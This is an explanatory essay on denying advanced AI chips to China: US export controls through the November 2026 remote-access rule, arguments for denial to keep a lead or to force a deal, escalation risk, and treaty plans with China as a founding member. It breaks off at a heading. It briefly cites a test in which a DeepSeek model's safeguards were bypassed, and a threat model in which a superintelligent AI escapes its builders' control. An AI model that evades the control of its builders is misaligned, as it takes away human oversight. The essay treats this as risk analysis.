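# Conflict and escalation risk from denying AI chips to a rival power

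## What chip denial is and where it stands in December 2026

Chip denial means blocking a state's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or rented computing power that runs on them. The United States has practiced it against China since October 2022, mainly to stay ahead, though it has eased the restrictions several times. Some people who want AI development to slow down see chip denial as a way to slow a major power that stays outside an agreement to do so, which in practice means China. A coalition that held back its own AI companies would gain little if that power carried on, and withholding chips is one of the few ways to slow it without its consent.

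The worry is how China might respond. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked the United States that December. China controls minerals that foreign factories depend on, could try to sabotage data centers, and claims Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

### Why the chips matter and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes trillions of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One Nvidia H200, a chip released in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in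 practice. At that rate, training the model would take roughly 4,750 years on a single H200 and about five weeks on 50,000 of them.

Those inputs are only illustrative, but even if they changed by a factor of a few, a few hundred chips would still not be enough. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so they need fast memory and fast links, and scattered machines are a poor substitute for a big cluster. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips. The computing power needed to train or run the most capable models is usually called frontier compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, equates two million H200s with approximately one AI lab the size of OpenAI.

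Very few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them but owns no chip factories, known as fabs. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The specialized memory that sits beside the processor comes almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one. China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, but its fabs have had to work without ASML's best machines.

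This is why a handful of governments could deny chips to anyone. The United States also claims authority over many goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule, so its controls reach chips that never enter the country.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The term "chip denial" describes an action, whatever the motive behind it. For example, the United States engages in chip denial if it refuses to license a shipment of Nvidia servers to Beijing.

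A pause is an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI models. "Pacing" is the milder form, which only limits speed. A treaty in which Washington and Beijing both capped the size of training runs would be a pause, and it would not require chip denial as long as both complied. Denial becomes relevant when a state, called the excluded state, stays outside the pause and the coalition tries to hold it back.

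Coercive denial means withholding chips until the target meets a stated demand. An example would be a coalition refusing to sell chips to China until it signs the cap. In the nearest real case, which was small, Washington stopped companies from selling chip-design software to China in May 2025 and let sales resume in July, after the two governments settled a deal on Chinese rare-earth exports.

Economic warfare aims to weaken a rival's overall power rather than to change one policy. The standard example is Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which no German concession on a single issue would have ended.

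A government that bans chip sales to a rival may see the ban as coercive denial, while the rival sees it as economic warfare. The difference depends on whether the ban comes with a demand the rival can meet, and whether the rival believes that meeting it would get the ban lifted.

### US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, has alternately tightened and loosened the controls.

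- October 2022: BIS begins to require licenses for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for advanced fabs. Nvidia soon designs slightly weaker chips that fall outside the limits.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the limits to catch those chips. It also extends the controls to more countries, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as the researcher Lennart Heim recounts in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. From November, companies with headquarters in China need a license for such chips wherever they take delivery.
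- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and blacklists about 140 companies.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15 as the date for compliance. That same month the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
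- December 8, 2025: After a ban and a reversal over a weaker chip, the H20, President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200.
- January 13, 2026: BIS puts this into effect. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials promise case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, if applicants meet security conditions.
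- May 31, 2026: BIS reminds exporters that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applies outside China, as Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz.
- November 16, 2026: BIS releases the rule on remote access.

The January loosening was significant. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best, and IFP cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million of them by that month, when Nvidia had 700,000 in inventory. While BIS was loosening controls on chip sales, members of Congress were pushing to restrict the renting of chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the two developments as mixed signals about US goals.

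US signals were still mixed in November. Days before the new rule, BIS extended its suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule until January 10, 2027. The Affiliates Rule would apply the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that they own by half or more. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce with China. This record is too inconsistent for Beijing to infer a single, steady US intention from it.

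### The rule of November 16, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) titled this rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), though press reports and law firms give it various names and dates. It is an interim final rule, so it binds from the day of publication, but BIS takes comments afterwards and may revise it. BIS dated its announcement November 15 and filed the text for public inspection on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it, and comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

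Under an executive order, the government now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so "SI semiconductors" in its documents means AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

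The rule addresses an old gap. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that export controls therefore did not stop data centers from renting chips to customers who could not have bought them. Chinese AI companies used this gap. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how these companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

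BIS attached the new condition to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The condition also covers turning an existing data center over to such customers, even when the owner had no part in the original export.

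"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or nearer 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than either number. Chips split between sites still count together if the sites work as one system.

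The second new requirement is a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center near Johor and wants 2,000 H200s to rent to a Chinese AI developer. Its supplier now needs a license for two reasons, the country and the tenant. If an American cloud company owned the data center, the supplier would need a license only because of the tenant. If the chips were already running for the Chinese tenant when the rule came out, the operator would have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. If the tenant were using the chips to recommend products in an online shop, the license requirement for serving that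 tenant would not apply, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems.

BIS will review applications from data centers that serve Chinese companies case by case rather than reject them all, and nobody outside the government knows yet how many it will approve. BIS also used the same rule to make it harder for fabs and packaging companies to show that chips made for designers in restricted countries are not AI chips, to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and to threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. It also took positions on whether earlier data center deals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those positions contestable.

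The first effects came quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold.

It is harder to establish how tight the controls were before. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Part of their public evidence is a mismatch in customs data. China records 75 times more server value arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending to China, though much of the gap arises because China registers where a server was made and Taiwan registers only its next stop.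 Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost and far more than ordinary ones do. Because this is an inference from prices, the total could be off by a good deal, but it is difficult to explain those prices without a large flow of AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

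### No pause is in force

No government has imposed or agreed to a pause on frontier AI. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

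Today's controls are competitive measures. BIS says they are meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, and it cites weapons, espionage and cyberattacks as the danger. It places no matching limit on American companies. It also doesn't name anything China could do to have the controls lifted, so they are not coercive denial. They are closer to economic warfare than their drafters would probably want to admit.

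Any prediction of how China would respond to chip denial meant to support a pause has to be extrapolated from this record, and it could overstate or understate the reaction. A coalition serious about a pause would have to deny chips far more strictly than Washington has, with no H200 sales and no million-chip leak, and China has not yet had to respond to anything like that. But a coalition that had also paused its own companies could tell Beijing so, which Washington cannot do now.

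Denial would lead to serious retaliation only if four conditions all held. China's leaders would have to see it as a hostile act rather than a safety measure or another trade dispute. They would have to expect decline, because if they thought Huawei would catch up in a few years, waiting would be the better plan. They would need a way to retaliate that was worth the harm to China itself. And they would have to doubt that any agreement would restore the chip supply, since a government that trusted such an agreement would do better to sign it than to fight. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%. They are probably not independent, though. Leaders who already see denial as an attempt to keep China down are also the least likely to believe a promise to lift it, which raises the figure.

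## The case for withholding chips, to keep a lead or to force a deal

Some people who favor chip denial want the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead in AI that they can be careful. Others want a threat strong enough to bring China into a mutual slowdown. Both groups would start with strict controls, so their policies look alike at first. But a government that wants a deal has to be willing to lift the controls, which a government that wants to keep a lead has no reason to do.

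### The lead argument

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known version of the lead argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He argued that chip controls mattered more now that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at a lower training cost, though many people took the release to mean that the controls had failed.

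He starts from the fact that models improve fairly predictably with more computing power. As an illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same performance for less money, and Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. AI companies spend the savings on training better models instead of buying fewer chips, because a better model is worth so much more. On this view, DeepSeek's low costs were roughly on trend, and they made each chip more useful to its owner.

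Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, he thought it might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and that temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

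In an interview with ChinaTalk a little later, Amodei explained why someone worried about AI safety should want a lead. Opponents of American safety laws often say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, and Amodei agreed. He proposed building a lead first, because a country that is two years ahead can spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It can get that lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, but going faster uses up the time it needs for caution. He added that the plan might be futile.

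The current lead is much shorter than two years. A Council on Foreign Relations article on AI talks puts China eight months behind, so six months of caution would cut the lead to two. This is why Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks Washington could secure one by cutting off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and blocking distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Otherwise, it expects Chinese labs to be only a few months behind in 2028. Companies on both sides would then be pressured to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs would be careful if they led. Only 3 of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards,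 a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that AI development needs energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Washington can't do much about that, but it can restrict China's access to chips. Chhabra considers chipmaking machines an even more durable source of leverage. A country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but to make its own it needs a full set of machines, which are exceptionally hard to copy.

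Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. That is a reason to check its numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Amodei's January 2025 essay appears to have overestimated how hard it is to smuggle chips on a large scale. He thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. At around $400,000 per eight-chip server, the restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues think have reached China would be worth roughly $40 billion to $50 billion. Supporters of denial can fairly reply that Washington barely tried to stop this trade until recently, but a lead that depends on export controls still needs far better enforcement than Amodei assumed.

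### How far China's chips lag behind

In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that the hardware gap was large because Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's best. They also pointed out that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to supply even its home market.

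Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, quantified the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from the fall of 2025. He thinks the measure that matters is total computing power, the quality of the chips times their quantity. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, had slightly worse specifications than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Nvidia's newest chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. Huawei's roadmap showed no chip better than the 910C until late 2027. By then Nvidia planned to have one with 26 times the performance of Huawei's best.

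McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027. At 26 Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip, Huawei would need to make roughly 200 million to match that. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026. Even with generous assumptions about how many chips work, making 200 million would take 11 million silicon wafers a year, compared with TSMC's entire output of 17 million.

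This calculation probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it assumes that both companies make only their best chips and it counts only raw operations. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, also matters a great deal for running models, and the same roadmaps imply a bandwidth gap of four to eight times. But McGuire has a lot of room for error, since he would be content with a tenfold lead in total computing power.

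He also distrusted more flattering accounts of Huawei, because American chipmakers had an incentive to talk up Chinese chips once Washington began to allow sales of chips only slightly better than China's best. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes a less flattering view from a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in 2025 called limited computing resources the most severe problem. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

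*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on December 2, 2026, gives the newest estimates. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including from foreign chips. In its looser scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers. In its stricter scenario, Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and renting chips and withdraws the H200 licenses.

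| Comparison | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip, 2025 | about 4× | Chhabra; ChinaTalk |
| Best chip, late 2027 (company roadmaps) | 26× | ChinaTalk |
| Nvidia's total output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25× | Anthropic |
| Nvidia's total output against Huawei's, 2027 | 50× | Anthropic |
| Computing power available, 2027 | 7× (looser) or 12× (stricter) | Rhodium Group |
| Computing power available, 2030 | 3–5× (looser) or 5–17× (stricter) | Rhodium Group |

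The gap in output is much wider than the gap in available computing power, mostly because Chinese companies run so many American-designed chips. Rhodium finds that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap in computing power from 6× to 12×. If US computing power stayed the same, that would halve China's. Washington could therefore close channels that supply about half of the computing power Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027, and it would be hard to find another peaceful measure with so large an effect so quickly.

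The effect of the controls by 2030 depends on how quickly China's fabs expand. If they expand slowly, looser controls would leave a 5× gap and stricter controls a 17× gap. If they expand quickly, the gaps would be 3× and 5×. Amodei more or less conceded this in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because the critical period would come by 2030.

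### The leverage argument

A lead can also give a country leverage in negotiations. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A commentator for Townhall (2026) argues that the talks produced no results because the United States lacked leverage then, and that it has leverage now. Anthropic similarly expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

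Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response to DeepSeek was collaboration. By October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they still wanted a mutual slowdown but thought the United States would have to threaten China to get one. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Throttling means slowing China's AI development from outside, and withholding chips is the most direct way to do that.

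A small table shows how such a threat could work. The payoffs are invented for illustration, on a scale where higher is better.

| Outcome | Coalition | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, and China can buy chips | 4 | 5 |
| Both pause, and China can buy chips | 6 | 4 |
| Both pause, but the coalition still withholds chips | 7 | 1 |
| China refuses to pause, and the coalition withholds chips | 5 | 2 |

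In this example, China prefers racing (5) to a fair pause (4) because its leaders hope to catch up and worry less about AI than the coalition does. If they worried more, they might prefer the pause without being threatened. As things stand they refuse it, but if they were certain that refusing meant losing the chips (2), they would sign, because the pause is better for them than that.

The third row is the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib warn about. It gives China 1, which is worse than the 2 it gets by refusing, so even a fully credible threat fails. Amodei's current position looks a lot like this row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If Goldstein and Salib are right, Beijing would probably turn that down.

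In reality China's leaders would be unsure about both the threat and the reward. Let *q* be their estimate of the chance that the coalition withholds chips if they refuse, and *p* their estimate of the chance that it sells chips if they sign. Signing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and refusing is worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*. China signs if 1 + 3*p* is greater than 5 − 3*q*, which means *p* + *q* must be more than 4/3. It would sign if it put both chances at 70%, but not at 60%. A more credible threat can make up for a less credible promise, but even if China is certain that the coalition would withhold chips, *p* must be above one third.

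The coalition's payoffs make both chances hard to raise. It does better by withholding chips after China signs (7) than by keeping its word (6), so Beijing has a reason to doubt the promise. It gains only one point by carrying out the threat (5) instead of letting the race go on (4), so the threat is a bluff if Chinese retaliation would lower its payoff by more than that.

Huawei's progress also affects whether the threat works. If Chinese fabs expand quickly, being denied foreign chips might be worth 3.5 to China instead of 2. Even a threat certain to be carried out would then work only if China were more than 83% sure that the coalition would keep its promise. Rhodium's figures for 2030 suggest that the threat would probably be much weaker by the end of the decade than it is now.

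### What the two arguments imply about war

Supporters of withholding chips to keep a lead think a close race is more dangerous than an American lead. Anthropic describes a neck-and-neck race as destabilizing and an overwhelming American advantage in AI as a powerful deterrent to aggression. If that is right, loosening chip controls to avoid provoking China would make a conflict more likely.

Supporters can also point out that China has lived with American chip controls since October 2022 without using force over them. It had been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before that, so it may have expected to lose access eventually. If Beijing has already planned for the controls, tightening them gives it little new reason to fight. But the controls leaked badly, and Beijing might not tolerate losing half of its computing power within a year.

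China's dependence on foreign chips could restrain it too. According to Chhabra, China spent more than $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than on any other import, including oil. A war over Taiwan would put much of that supply at risk. This deterrent works only while China still has imports to lose, and a coalition that has already cut off AI chips can no longer threaten to withhold them. But AI chips are only part of those imports, and as long as the coalition keeps selling China the ordinary chips that go into cars and phones, Beijing still has a strong economic reason to avoid a war.

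In the introduction to its interview with McGuire, ChinaTalk says the United States has "escalation dominance", the ability to outmatch China at each step of a trade war. The mid-2025 deal that traded software for rare earths is weak evidence for this claim.

Military deterrence is harder to assess. A chip ban doesn't change the forces around Taiwan, so if fear of war with the United States has held China back until now, it should continue to do so. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubted that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a country with very powerful AI, which might learn to find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He concluded that China must not get such AI first. Chinese leaders who shared his view would fear an American lead for the same reason, and they would have the most to gain from acting while their own deterrent still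 worked. A more decisive AI lead would therefore strengthen the case for denial but also increase the danger that China would fight to prevent it.

Under the leverage argument, China has a way out. In the table, if China faced denial and no offer, it would fight if it valued war at more than 2. If it were offered a fair pause, with a promise it believed, it would fight only if it valued war at more than 4. An offer that Beijing doesn't believe does little to reduce the risk of war.

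The argument for keeping a lead holds only if Huawei stays far behind until around 2030, Washington stops most chip smuggling and renting, and Beijing tolerates a widening gap. American companies also have to use their lead to work on safety, and so far they have mostly used it to go faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and called on the industry to slow down. For the leverage argument, the gap doesn't have to last as long, but China's leaders have to believe both the threat and the promise. They also have to lack a way to make denial too damaging for the coalition, and China's hold on critical minerals may give them one.

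## The case against denial: trade and negotiated inclusion

Some opponents of chip denial would keep selling chips to China, because they think a customer that depends on those chips is safer than a rival with little to lose from a conflict. Others would offer China a founding role in a pause on AI development, with the same limits and inspections as the United States. Trade might help keep the peace but would not slow AI development in either country, whereas a treaty would slow it in both if they signed it and it worked.

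### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The case for trade rests largely on software. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. Nvidia and the officials who favor sales argue that Chinese companies won't switch as long as they can buy American chips. Huawei then earns less money to spend on better chips and has fewer customers to find faults in its software. A ban instead gives Huawei some of the world's largest AI developers as captive buyers.

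Supporters of controls have used the same logic elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. The rule's drafters did not want to supply China itself.

Nvidia's sales to China probably don't slow Huawei much at present. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had ordered more than three times as many H200s as Huawei reportedly planned to make of its best chips all year. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei. The dependence argument should get stronger once Chinese fabs make enough chips for buyers to have a real choice. Even then, Beijing could keep subsidizing its chip industry for security reasons, as it did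 for years before the controls.

Trade has another drawback for anyone who wants a pause. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to stop selling at some point, so trade may postpone denial rather than replace it. China's AI companies get faster while the sales continue.

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), technology policy analyst Paul Triolo argues that an AI race between the United States and China would have many losers and no winners. He also points out that Washington's controls pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. On this view, the race framing is itself dangerous because, if only one country can win, Beijing will read each new control as an attempt to make China lose, and Washington will read each Chinese advance as a threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence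 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw on Triolo's essay when they warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Softer language would only help so much, though. A country that lost half of its computing power would notice, whatever Washington called the policy.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They don't defend these beliefs. They argue that anyone who holds them should be afraid of racing:

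1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the leap in capability has to be too fast for rivals to match, and it has to undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A country that was losing the race would therefore have reason to attack before the winner finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, if the project were secret, or if it expected to win. But ignorance contradicts the second premise, a project this large would be very hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win might be right.
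4. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control. Very fast progress makes losing control more likely, and a race leaves less time to prevent it.
5. Whoever controlled such an AI would have enormous power at home too, which in the United States would probably mean the end of liberal democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to show restraint if the other does the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does.

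Whether inspections can sustain mutual restraint depends on how much each country values racing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and restraint while the other races 0. If *r* is the chance that the other side complies, restraint is worth 4*r* and racing is worth 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + *r*. Restraint is better if *r* is above two-thirds, and good inspections might raise it that high. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be worth 2 + 3*r*, which is always more than 4*r*, so inspections alone could not sustain the agreement even if each side were certain the other would comply. Goldstein and Salib want a threat because they doubt that China would accept a slowdown without one. If Katzke and Futerman are right about what China's leaders prefer, or would prefer once they understood the stakes,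 proof that the United States was complying could be enough.

The second premise looks like the weakest. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war (one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later) less likely, but it would also make leaders careless about losing control of AI. They give two more reasons to doubt that either country would attack: an attack might not destroy the other's AI program, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

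They don't find this entirely reassuring, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and seeing AI systems rapidly improve themselves could frighten a government into taking similar risks. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to build it first. They blame the idea of a race mainly on Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. They note that even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

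China's public behavior is limited evidence of whether it is racing, because a government with a secret program would also say little. But such a program would need many chips, and Chinese AI companies already complain of a shortage. If China isn't racing, strict denial could persuade it to start. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold.

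These arguments are strongest against using chip denial to build a decisive lead. They are weaker against a coalition that withholds chips while also stopping its own companies, because that coalition would not be about to gain such a lead.

### Two plans with China as a founding member

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that could halt work on superintelligence for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The institute, a nonprofit, considers the risk of human extinction high enough to justify this. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they think no agreement would be viable without both countries.

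Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use sixty times that limit, and even DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members must also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer.

To enforce the limits, members have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a banned model on a cluster below the inspection threshold would be impractical.

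China would get a lot in return. China and the United States would be the only initial members of the executive council, which would act by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could buy AI chips again, but their use would be subject to inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead.

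The treaty would be stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, because a country could join, build up its fabs and then leave. The whole council would have to consent to any transfer of those machines, even between members. China would have chips under the treaty, but Washington could still limit its ability to make them by continuing to keep ASML's best machines out of the country. Beijing could likewise keep those machines out of new American fabs.

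The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries that stay outside. If an outsider works toward superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and visa bans, and then turn to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. They may not occupy territory or overthrow a government. Members can take the same measures against a member that breaks the rules. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to be able to bring in or hold back nearly everyone else, but they have much less to offer on what to do if China refuses.

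The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, aims for a slowdown rather than a long halt. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents its recommendation as a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would first take joint control of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the power demands of large data centers, and move them to sites that both governments can audit.

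According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040: Plan A*, all training of new models stops at first. Training resumes under a system in which companies publish their algorithms but keep the finished models' parameters private. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace.

Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and it assumes that China would use the rest to cheat. In its scenario, a secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s at the start of 2029, compared with around 200 million worldwide. It calculates that gaining a decisive advantage with so little computing power would take more than a decade.

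In this scenario, China signs the agreement because it is losing, and enforced parity would improve its position. It also sees American research. Smaller countries get data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth AI produces. A country that refused to sign would presumably get no chips, since factories would sell only to licensed customers.

The main safeguard against the United States or China breaking the deal would be "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's computers were within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them.

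Both plans would be pauses that bind their sponsors to the limits they ask of others. Both also keep chip denial in reserve, but for use against countries other than China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Official diplomacy in 2026 has been much more modest. Its main steps were a summit in Beijing in May, an AI safety channel in September and the "minimum guardrails" of November 19, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The clearest point of agreement from Shenzhen is the pledge on human involvement in military decisions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed. The safety channel lets officials discuss limits but doesn't set any, and the two governments have not announced a cap on training.

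The military pledge would also not slow the development of more capable models. The channel is probably more useful than the pledge to people who want a pause, because negotiators could use it to work out what each country would let the other inspect.

### Would China cheat?

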